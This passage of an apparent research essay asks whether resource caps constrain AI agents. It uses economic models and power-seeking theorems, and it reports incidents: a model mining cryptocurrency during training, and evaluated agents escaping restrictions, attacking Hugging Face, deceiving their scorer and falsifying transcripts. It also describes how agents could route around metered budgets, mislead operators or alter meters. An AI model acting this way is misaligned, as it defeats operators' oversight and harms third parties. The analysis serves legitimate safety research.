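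When the resources are complements, the cap reduces acquisition of both. However, one more unit of *x* would now bring a tenth pair into use, adding about 12 to the agent's payoff, minus 3 for acquiring the unit, so the agent would give up almost 9 for a slightly higher cap. A cap therefore redirects acquisition only towards substitutes, and with complements it gives the agent an incentive to raise the cap.

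A low shadow price can be misleading. Without *y*, a cap of 9 on *x* would have a shadow price of 11. With *y* available, the shadow price is only 1, because an agent that can use *y* instead has less reason to loosen the cap. The shadow price also describes only small changes to the cap. In the table, removing the cap is worth about the same in both cases, although the shadow prices differ by a factor of nine.

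A meter that shows unused budget can mislead in the same way. If *y* cost 0.5 a unit, the agent would use no *x*, with or without a cap, and take 239 units of *y*. An operator who watched only the meter for *x* would see an unused budget and an agent that seemed to need no resources.

The substitutes example also shows why a penalty is not quite the same as a cap. A charge equal to the shadow price raises the cost of *x* from 1 to 2, the same as *y*. The agent is then indifferent among all plans that use 59 units in total, including one with 59 units of *x* and none of *y*, so the charge alone does not keep *x* at 9.

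### The general rule

The operations researcher Donald Topkis proved a theorem that covers both examples. It depends on whether having more *x* makes extra *y* more or less valuable. If extra *y* is never worth more when the agent has more *x*, then reducing *x* never reduces the best amount of *y*. If extra *y* is never worth less when the agent has more *x*, reducing *x* never increases the best amount of *y*. (If several amounts are equally good, the theorem compares the highest with the highest and the lowest with the lowest.)

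If *x* and *y* are substitutes, extra units of *y* are worth at least as much when *x* is scarce as when it is plentiful. So if 10 units of *y* were better than 4 when *x* was plentiful, the six extra units were worth more than they cost, and they still are when *x* is scarce. This argument does not require smooth curves or divisible resources, so it also applies to an agent that buys whole servers. In the fork with seventeen end states, the agent could take the uncounted route with or without the cap, and closing the counted route made the uncounted one the best choice for more goals.

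Some resources fall between the two cases. If the agent earns 120 ln *x* + 120 ln *y* before costs, its output depends on the product of the two resources, and it can produce nothing without both. Without a cap, the best amounts are 120 of *x* and 60 of *y*. If a cap limits *x* to 9, the best amount of *y* is still 60. The agent needs more *y* for each unit of output when *x* is scarce, but it also produces less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

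The argument also applies to several uncounted resources taken as a bundle. If having less *x* never makes additions to the bundle less valuable, a cap on *x* cannot reduce every uncounted resource at once, unless the smaller bundle was just as good before the cap. The cap can still reduce one of them. For example, a cap on rented servers might lead an agent to use a customer's machines so heavily that it no longer needs its free trial accounts.

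Whether a cap shifts an agent to other resources depends on the agent's goal as well as the technology. Suppose a job takes 100 server-days. An agent with ten servers finishes in ten days, and an agent limited to two servers takes fifty. Servers and time are both essential, but the amount of work is fixed, so fewer servers mean more time. If the agent could choose how much work to do, it might respond to the cap by doing less. A cap is therefore more likely to redirect an agent that has to reach a fixed target than one that can scale down, as long as the target is still within reach.

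### What could replace computing power, money and energy

Whether a given uncounted resource is a substitute depends on the task:

| Uncounted resource | What it can replace | Where this works | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | money | purchases for which the bill arrives after the meter takes its reading | sellers who want payment first |
| Other people's hardware | computing power and the energy to run it | work that splits into independent parts, such as separate documents | work whose parts must constantly exchange results |
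| Data | computing power | questions that someone has already answered | new material, which needs more computing power to process |
| Access rights | money | services for which somebody else already pays | services with no account to borrow |
| Influence over people | money | work or equipment that people will provide for nothing | sellers who respond only to payment |
| Time | servers, under a cap on holdings or on the rate of use | jobs with no deadline | a cap on total use |

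The evidence for these entries differs in strength. The entry for time follows from arithmetic, and the entry for credit follows from the definition of credit. The entry for other people's hardware holds because a document takes the same processing on any suitable machine. For data, access rights and influence, the table shows only that substitution is possible. The models discussed so far contain no measurements of how much an actual AI system would have to give up to make the exchange.

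A cap's design also affects how its shadow price depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1,000 when it completes the job of 100 server-days. A third server would shorten the job from 50 days to about 33. This is worth 110 with γ = 0.99 but only 16 with γ = 0.999, because a patient agent loses little by waiting. Patience instead raised the value of the ten units that kept the document-processing agent running, because those units ran out and waiting could not bring them back.

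Computing power and energy are mostly complements, since a server needs electricity to run. A server that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, so a daily limit of 12 kilowatt-hours would leave no power for a second such server on the same supply, whoever owned it. An energy cap may therefore restrict hardware that a cap on rented servers would miss. It would not restrict machines elsewhere, which run on someone else's electricity. Neither cap would limit gains from better software. If a new program halved the computation needed for each document, the agent could process twice as many with the same server and power.

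Money is harder to classify because it buys most other things. A spending cap reduces purchases of servers and electricity together, but it makes resources the agent can get for free more attractive. Access rights and influence often work together with other resources. For example, a password and an idle machine are each of little use alone, but together they can replace a purchase that the cap forbids.

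An agent can also use influence to raise the cap itself. With complements, the agent in the example gains nothing from more *y*, but it would give up almost 9 units of *y* for one more unit of *x*. Foster suggests that an agent running low on resources should negotiate for more, and that would be the natural move here. Asking an operator for more is harmless if the operator can refuse, but the agent has the same reason to mislead the operator if that works better.

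An agent may also be able to create a new substitute. Gans notes that paperclip production currently requires particular metals and equipment, so even a powerful paperclip AI would at first leave other resources alone. In his model, the AI can invest an amount θ in technology that gives it access to *r*(θ) resources in total, and it keeps investing until one more unit of investment adds only one more unit of resources. It invests only to increase its supply.

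A cap can create this reason. In the substitutes example, suppose the agent cannot use *y* until it develops a technique for it. Without the cap, the technique is worth nothing because the agent does better with *x* anyway. With the cap, it is worth 115, the difference between the agent's best total with *y* and its best total without it. The cap may therefore make a list of substitutes incomplete, even if the list was complete when the cap took effect.

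### What multitask contracts add

Economists studied incomplete measurement before AI researchers did, mainly in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

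In the model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it cannot. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the school's gains from slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of effort on thinking that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. If the two kinds of teaching are equally valuable and each extra unit displaces half a unit, the best bonus is half the value of basic skills. If teaching basic skills instead makes teaching thinking easier, and each unit adds half a unit of effort on thinking, the best bonus is one and a half times the value of basic skills. The formula assumes that teachers do some teaching of both kinds without extra pay.

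A bonus draws effort towards the measured activity and away from its substitutes. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a cap, which pushes acquisition away from the counted resource and towards its substitutes. The best strength for a bonus or a cap depends on how much effort or acquisition it shifts in this way.

In the substitutes example, any cap on *x* between 59 and 119 reduces the agent's holdings without leading it to take any *y*, because another unit of *y* would add less than its cost of 2. Below 59, the agent replaces each unit of *x* that the cap removes with a unit of *y*. If a designer considers uncounted resources even slightly more dangerous than counted ones, perhaps because nobody can monitor them, a cap of 59 is better than a cap of 9. If uncounted resources are more than 2.2 times as dangerous, a cap of 9 is worse than no cap, because the agent would hold 9 units of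 *x* and 50 of *y*, and 9 + 50 × 2.2 = 119.

Other parts of the theory do not apply to resource budgets. The worker in the model must bear risk and dislikes effort beyond a certain point, which explains why some contracts should pay a fixed wage. An optimal agent in an MDP need not have either feature. The employer also wants more of the unmeasured activities, while the designer of a budget usually wants less uncounted acquisition.

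Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse restrictions on private activities, which are closer to a cap. An employer often finds it easier to ban an activity than to limit it. For instance, a rule against personal phone calls at work is easier to enforce than one limiting them to 2% of working hours. In the model, the employer chooses which private activities to permit, and the worker divides their time between these and the employer's task.

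In this model, a worker banned from one private activity spends all the freed time on the employer's task and none of it on other private activities. This happens because each hour on the employer's task earns him the same amount, however many hours he has already spent on it. He pursues each permitted activity until another hour of it is worth no more to him than an hour on the employer's task, and banning a different activity doesn't change that comparison.

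The result identifies a case where a cap on one resource leaves the demand for others unchanged. If processing documents always gave the agent the same return for its effort, it would respond to a ban on buying servers by putting the freed effort into documents. In the substitutes example, however, the counted and uncounted resources share diminishing returns, so losing one makes the other more valuable, and the agent has no alternative with a constant return.

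Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that constraints can replace performance incentives, and that employers should restrict outside activities most when they cannot measure the main job well. They cite evidence from the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own sales staff, whom they can control more closely, when individual sales were hard to measure. This supports the theory for firms and their employees. Whether the theory also describes an AI agent depends on whether the agent weighs its options in a similar way.

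### Objectives that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective itself includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. A physical constraint limits how high all the attributes can be together. Once the world reaches that limit, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this created to raise an attribute the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

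This model can include a cap. Suppose a person cares about the documents a robot processes, the machine time left for other users and the electricity left for the neighbours. Each starts at 10 and cannot fall below 0, and their total cannot exceed 36. The person's utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, which is 9.5 at the start. The robot's objective includes only documents.

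| What the robot must keep at 10 | Documents | Machine time | Electricity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 36 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| electricity | 26 | 0 | 10 | 8.3 |
| machine time and electricity | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10.3 |

Protecting only electricity limits the damage but leaves machine time unprotected. The theorem's proof still applies to any unprotected attribute, so a rule that protects all but one still leaves that one at its minimum. The person ends up better off than at the start only if the robot has to keep both electricity and machine time constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the attributes the objective omits stay fixed and it values the others as the person does, any gain for the robot is a gain for the person. They expect keeping the omitted attributes fixed to be hard, because these are probably numerous and partly unknown.

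The theorem does not show that a cap shifts acquisition to uncounted resources. The robot takes all of the machine time even when nothing protects electricity, so the cap does not cause the loss. In this model, the robot gives up nothing by taking an unmentioned attribute, so it has no reason to wait until an easier option is unavailable. A cap can redirect the robot only if the uncounted resource is harder to get or less useful than the counted one, like *y* in the earlier example. The theorem also concerns attributes that the person values, and a resource can be useful to an agent even if nobody else values it.

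The second theorem is more favourable to caps. Roughly, it assumes that any large enough change to the world is either physically impossible or bad for the person. Under that assumption, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. A cap that puts a floor under an attribute prevents that attribute from causing an unlimited loss. This supports the capacity argument, because the floor holds whatever the robot's objective is. However, the theorem still applies if even one other attribute has no floor.

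Designers rarely know in advance every attribute or resource that matters, so a fixed list will probably be incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which are routinely incomplete because writing a complete one is impossible or too costly. Businesses sometimes sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when they learn more. The operators of a budget could similarly add resources to the list as they discover what the agent uses in place of the counted ones.

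Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which a comparable process works for objectives. The person updates the robot's objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to how much of the shared limit they use up. If the robot lowers an attribute left out of the objective only to raise one that is in it, and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step leaves the person better off until the most important attributes all matter equally.

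The condition on speed is a kind of rate cap that applies to every attribute, mentioned or not. A limit on computing power per day meets this condition only to the extent that the agent needs computing power to change things quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot not interfere with the person's ability to update its objective. A budget that operators revise depends on the same requirement, and an agent facing a binding cap with no substitutes has the strongest reason to interfere.

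## Whether trained AI systems behave as the theorems describe

The agents in the examples so far find the best plan within a cap, know what another unit would be worth to them, and switch to a substitute whenever that benefits them. Premise 4 of the incentive argument is that real AI systems act enough like these agents for the other premises to matter. One might doubt this because counting rearranged goals is a poor way to predict what any agent will do, or because trained systems differ too much from ideal planners. Thorstad's objections mainly concern the counting. Whether trained systems are enough like ideal planners is partly an empirical question, and two incidents now provide evidence about this.

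### Dreamland

Thorstad modifies the earlier environment of two rooms and a shutdown state by replacing the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave, and each state consists of some harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. Entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as entering a room, for most goals and at every discount rate, by Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9. The reasoning that implied agents would avoid shutdown now implies they would retire to harmless activity.

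Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept the prediction, but then we could easily remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the states in Dreamland are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but anyone who gives it is no longer inferring what an agent will do from the number of states it can reach, and the conclusion about shutdown depended on that inference.

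The second reply is stronger. A defender could require a model to treat two situations as separate states only if the difference matters under plausible goals. Few goals depend on the difference between one flock of imaginary sheep and another, but many depend on whether a document has been processed. By that standard, shutdown is one outcome and the world outside contains many. The standard is reasonable, but applying it requires judging which goals are plausible, and counting rearrangements was attractive because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

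The same problem affects claims about what a budget does to an agent's incentives. In the fork with seventeen end states, merging some outcomes changed the percentages, and dividing shutdown changes them much more. The agent there has sixteen alternatives to shutdown without a cap, eight with the counted route closed and two with both routes closed. Suppose a modeller replaces the shutdown state with a Dreamland of *k* states, and the rewards are again independent draws from one distribution. If *m* alternatives remain, the best end state lies in Dreamland with probability *k*/(*k* + *m*):

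| States in place of shutdown | No cap | Counted route closed | Both routes closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 11% | 33% |
| 16 | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 100 | 86% | 93% | 98% |

Closing the counted route raises the first figure from 6% to 11%. Dividing shutdown into a hundred states, with no cap, raises it to 86%. A modeller could make this division without changing anything in the world, for instance by recording which of a hundred messages the agent writes to a log before it stops. Two teams could therefore verify the same cap on the same agent and reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent tends to accept shutdown.

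The verified statement still holds as long as the world model tracks the meter correctly, because whether the agent used more than 100 units doesn't depend on how the model divides up the agent's other circumstances.

### Goals an agent could easily have had

Thorstad also objects to the rearrangements themselves, which he calls motivationally inert. An agent pursues the goal it has, so the fact that most rearrangements of that goal favour something else is not direct evidence of how it will behave. He suggests that the theorems are best interpreted as showing that an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the rearranged goals.

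He doubts that this is true of an intelligent agent with reasonable training. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values describes a person who likes robbery and hates helping, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements of the values would favour a crime, but the chance that he would have grown up to commit one would hardly change.

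The document-processing agent is a less dramatic example. One rearrangement of its rewards assigns 3 to Installing. A badly trained agent might value the wrong measure of documents processed, but it is hard to think of a training error that would make it value installation for its own sake. The theorems still count that rearrangement as much as any other.

Thorstad gives examples of training going wrong. An agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another, which learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. To illustrate, he told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider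 giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is weak evidence about conduct, because a system can give the right answer to a moral question and still act differently during a long task. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad makes the related complaint that the theorems treat agents as both wise and foolish, clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. A critic of budgets can make the same mistake by imagining an agent that can find a neighbour's idle machines but can't work out why its operator set a limit.

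Under this objection, the better question for a budget may be whether the agent's actual goal has any use for more than the cap allows, rather than how many rearrangements of a goal favor having more. The earlier result that more budget is never worse still holds, because it doesn't depend on counting rearrangements. But it can predict an agent's behavior only if the agent plans well enough to notice what it could gain from a larger budget.

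### Goals that training leaves open

Defenders of the theorems can reply that premise 4 does not require optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to any retargetable procedure, and Turner warned in his thesis that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. This reply addresses the objection that real systems are not optimal, but not Thorstad's objection, because the theorem still gives every permitted setting the same weight.

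Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the weighting more directly. They consider only the training-compatible goal set, which is every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In their example, the video game *CoinRun*, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both explained the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

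Suppose that after training, the document-processing agent arrives at a hosting site it has never seen, where it can shut down or settle in any of *n* new states. Training has fixed how much the agent values the old states but not the new ones, so exchanging the rewards of two new states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Exchanging the rewards of shutdown and any of the *n* states turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. The counting argument for retargetable procedures then implies that the second kind of goal outnumbers the first by at least *n* to one, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% for nine states.

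A state counts towards *n* only if the agent is patient enough that its discounted number of days there exceeds one, because Krakovna and Kramar let it collect the shutdown reward only once. If the agent can enter a state tomorrow and stay there, the number is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. If it takes thirty days to get there, the number falls to 0.47 and the state doesn't count. With the same thirty-day delay and γ = 0.99, the number is about 75, so the state counts.

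A cap can lower *n* by closing off some of the new states. If every end state in the fork were new to the agent, the share of goals that avoid shutdown would be at least 94% without a cap, 89% with the counted route closed and 67% with both routes closed. The theorem also points to a weakness in testing an agent under a cap. If the agent never encounters a customer's idle machines during training, its good behaviour then is no evidence of how it would value them.

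Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. Besides a finite model and a high discount rate, they assume that:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones;
- no reward is negative;
- the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

Thorstad's objection applies in a weaker form to the random choice. The *CoinRun* agent learned an unintended goal, running to the end of a level, but that goal is closely related to what its designers wanted. An arbitrary exchange of rewards would rarely produce a goal so close to the intended one.

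The assumption about negative rewards also matters more than it seems. In Turner and colleagues' model, adding the same number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because every policy collects the extra amount every day. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, an agent that shuts down stops collecting. Suppose each working day is worth −1, perhaps because the designer penalizes electricity use, and shutdown is worth 0. The agent shuts down at once. Adding 2 to both rewards makes a working day worth 1 and shutdown worth 2. With γ = 0.9, working is then worth 10 from tomorrow onward, compared with 2 for shutdown, so the agent stays on. The theorem doesn't cover goals that penalize the agent for every day it runs, although they are an obvious choice for a designer who wants to limit resource use.

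*The Veto Variable* (2026), which discusses human override of AI systems, says the result replaces one idealisation with another, since the theorem no longer assumes an optimal policy but does assume a goal that fits the training. It concludes that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking for optimal policies, for learned goals under such assumptions, and in small simulated worlds. Whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable remains an open empirical question.

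### Turner's later view

Turner himself now doubts that results about optimal policies apply to trained ones. As *The Veto Variable* notes, he has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. During reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever produced the successful behaviour, so the resulting system may not pursue reward or even represent it.

Turner has gone further in an online exchange about his theorems. A critic told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, need infinite computation, and be more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner replied that physicists treat a cow as a sphere to work out how it rolls downhill, and add the details afterwards. He later added a note to one of his own comments saying that he had been very wrong to disagree with the critic, and that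 not listening had made his work much less useful. He still thinks we can learn interesting things from the theorems about the goals a system represents internally when it plans.

On this revised view, premise 4 depends on whether the system contains a planner with goals of its own, and on what those goals are, rather than on how close the system's behaviour is to the optimum for its training reward. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards from any function that the trained system optimises internally. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that the theorems about MDPs also assume a goal that adds up separate rewards over time. An internal goal need not have that form.

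*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes an argument for power-seeking that doesn't rely on optimal policies. It argues that a system with broad, undesirable goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. Once it detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If this is right, an agent's compliance with a cap during testing is weak evidence that it will comply afterwards. But the argument assumes that the system has acquired broad goals and can recognise when supervision ends, and the theorems do not address whether training produces such a system.

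### A model that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, a language model that writes and runs software. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the developers compared the alert times with their training records. The alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the relevant steps itself.

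The agent diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from training to mining. In another instance, it opened an outside connection that could have weakened the operators' control. The developers say that no prompt called for this behaviour and that the tasks didn't require it. They call it an instrumental side effect of using tools during reinforcement learning.

There is little evidence for calling the mining "instrumental". The developers don't report how many times it happened and did not test what motivated it. In Omohundro's account, a chess-playing robot wants money because it can buy chess books. ROME was learning to complete programming tasks, and the developers describe no way that coins would have helped. Trying commands at random, or repeating scripts common in its training data, would explain the reported facts about as well as a plan to acquire money.

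The case matters for budgets because the agent mined with GPUs that its operators had already given it, so a cap on the number of GPUs would not have flagged the mining. A cap on total use would have limited the waste, but an hour of mining would have counted the same as an hour of training. Mining also converts compute, which operators commonly meter, into cryptocurrency, which they may not be tracking at all.

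### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger and much better documented incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent model used only for internal research. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone without open internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got past these restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

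OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in general terms the limits on access and communication that the agents bypassed. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. None of these limits was a cap on computing power, money or energy.

The fullest account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

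Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness did not allow anyone to break into the program. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the strings of data that prove success on a task. They held back from submitting these strings because they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. So they looked for a general way to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to METR, stealing answers seems to have been a less important motive. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented a check on how the strings were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

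This behaviour was not close to optimal, because an agent with an accurate model of the scorer would have submitted the string and stopped. The agents acquired many of the resources that a budget might not count, including other people's access credentials, a cloud machine that somebody else had rented, and the work of hundreds of other agents. Mistaken beliefs made them seek more than they needed. The incident suggests that a system can pursue useful means to an end without being close to optimal, which is the part of premise 4 on which the incentive argument most depends.

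In another respect, the agents did the opposite of what one would expect from the theorems about shutdown. Some volunteered for experiments that risked wrecking their own runs, because the results would help the group. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to take part. Several recruits crashed or ended their own runs. This loosely resembles the gambling that Jarne Ornia and colleagues predict for agents near the end of their budgets, since an agent that has almost exhausted its budget on an impossible task has little to lose. But the recruits were taking risks for others, not to improve their own scores.

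Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o also looks different in light of METR's findings, because the agents' moral understanding was adequate but didn't determine what they did. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. They reasoned that the research into cheating would be broadly useful, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

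METR's investigation covered only about a week of activity and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators analysed the transcripts with AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was withheld except where noted. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, it found that a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software from its products. An instruction to stay within bounds is only one of the many settings that Turner and Tadepalli count, but operators do use it.

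### Task completion, reward hacking and power-seeking

Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models were acting only to solve the evaluation problem. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These remarks are consistent with power-seeking, since Omohundro's chess-playing robot steals resources without aiming to break things.

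Still, three explanations of the same conduct have different implications for a budget. An agent may take extra resources because its assigned task requires them. It may be reward hacking, which means earning the reward in an unintended way without doing the task as its designers meant. Or it may be seeking power in the broader sense, by gathering means that would serve many tasks. The explanations can overlap, but they lead to different expectations:

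| Explanation | When the task is easy | When the task is over |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | the agent takes nothing extra | it stops |
| Reward hacking | it takes a shortcut if one is cheaper | it stops once the score is safe |
| Power-seeking | it still gathers useful means | it keeps what it has gathered |

The evidence from the Hugging Face incident mostly fits task completion and reward hacking. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This ratio may overstate the effect of difficulty on motive, because agents with easier tasks may have finished before they found the board. Still, agents seem to have rarely looked for outside help when they could manage without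 it.

OpenAI also found signs that training had encouraged the behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a reward, which reinforced what it had done. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no such function, so it gained control of the machine and changed the time there. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the internal model. An agent trained in this way might seek access out of habit, without reasoning that access would help it reach its goal.

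The advantage of a slack cap is that it makes the task feasible within its budget, which is probably enough to stop an agent from looking for more resources if the cause is the task's difficulty. It may not be enough if the cause is habit. The ROME case looks least like task completion, since mining contributed nothing to the tasks, but that doesn't show the agent was gathering resources for other purposes.

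The agents' attempts to deceive their automated scorer raise a problem for any budget that relies on a meter. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset clearly expressed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying the record of some of their actions. The falsifications METR saw were small tests. METR describes altered outputs in the transcripts it received, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and saw little or no sign that they aimed to deceive people. A meter is also an automated measurement, so an agent whose score depends on staying within budget has a similar reason to interfere with it.

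One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. The two views are compatible, because a system can cause the harm that people fear from power-seeking without having a general desire for power.

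The incident also cannot confirm the theorems' main claim, even if every agent was reasoning instrumentally, because that claim concerns a range of goals. A test of instrumental convergence has to vary the goal, and these agents all had much the same goal of getting a passing score on a task.

### Varying the cap

OpenAI's data do include one kind of budget. OpenAI gave agents different allowances of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while thinking, and agents with larger allowances were more likely to take part in the message board. Taken at face value, a tighter cap on reasoning was associated with less use of uncounted resources, so reasoning and outside help behaved like complements, in the terms of the previous section.

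The comparison cannot settle whether caps redirect agents. Agents that run longer have more time to come across the board, so a small allowance could have reduced participation just by ending runs early, even if it made the agents that did find a substitute more likely to use it. OpenAI chose the allowances to measure the models' maximum ability, not to find out what agents do when they run short.

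An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give the document-processing agent a batch of work in a sealed test environment and cap its server time at half, exactly, or twice what the job needs. Some runs would also include a simulated customer's idle machines, which the agent has no permission to use. The agent would get the same reasoning allowance in every run, so that the cap doesn't also limit how much it can explore the environment. The researchers would record how often the agent uses the idle machines, asks for a higher cap or tries to alter the meter.

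Three outcomes would be informative:

- If caps redirect acquisition, use of the idle machines should be rare while the cap is slack and rise sharply once it falls below what the job needs.
- If caps remove the incentive to acquire resources, a tighter cap should not lead to more attempts of any kind.
- If agents acquire resources out of habit, the rate should be similar at every cap, including the most generous.

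The researchers would have to repeat the test with several goals, including some for which extra computing power is useless. They could also let some agents scale down the work, since an agent with a fixed target has more reason to look for substitutes. With 200 runs in each condition, a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of runs that use idle machines would be more than three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If the rates were ten times lower, the researchers would need more than 2,000 runs per condition for the same confidence. The test would still leave some doubt, because agents that reason about how a scorer works may also notice that the customer is not real.

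### Doubt that applies to both sides

The weak support for premise 4 counts against the incentive argument. If an agent acts out of habit, or has an internal goal that nobody has identified, the cap may not change its tendency to acquire things.

The claim that agents are bound to evade budgets also assumes that they are optimal. The agents that switched to a substitute for the capped resource, or would have given something up for a higher cap, were hypothetical and calculated perfectly. A trained system might never notice the substitute, might treat the cap as an instruction, or might stop when its allowance runs out. Someone who rejects the power-seeking theorems because real systems are not optimal cannot use the behaviour of optimal agents to show that every cap will fail.

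The incidents support the narrower expectation that capable systems sometimes get around a limit that keeps them from a passing score, especially when the task is impossible as set. They are a reason to test a cap against agents that are trying hard to get around it, but a much weaker reason to expect the same effort from an agent that can easily do its work within its budget.

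## Justifying a budget by what it makes impossible

The evidence about trained systems leaves their motives unclear, but the capacity argument doesn't depend on motives, because a cap that holds for all policies limits an agent even if nobody understands its motives. A verifier can give a short proof that a cap holds for all policies in a world model.

### A proof about every policy at once

The proof starts by naming a resource and a unit. Suppose the document-processing agent buys services from an account, and its operators want it never to hold more than $500. Each day its holdings change as follows:

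new holdings = old holdings + counted inflow + uncounted inflow − spending

Counted inflow is money that arrives through the operators' payment gate, which records every deposit and blocks any that would take the balance above $500. Uncounted inflow is money that reaches the agent any other way, and for now we assume there is none.

The proof that the cap holds every day is by induction. The operators open the account with at most $500. If the agent holds at most $500 on one day, it also holds at most $500 on the next, because the gate lets in only deposits that keep the balance at or below $500, and spending can only lower it.

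The argument doesn't depend on the agent's reward function or policy, so it applies to an agent that maximises documents, an agent that is trying to take over the hosting company, and an agent that picks its actions at random.

A verifier can get this generality by allowing for every choice the agent could make. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this for people, who are too complex to predict. The world model lists every way a person might behave, and the verifier checks the specification against each one. If the verifier treats the agent the same way, nobody has to interpret the agent's neural network.

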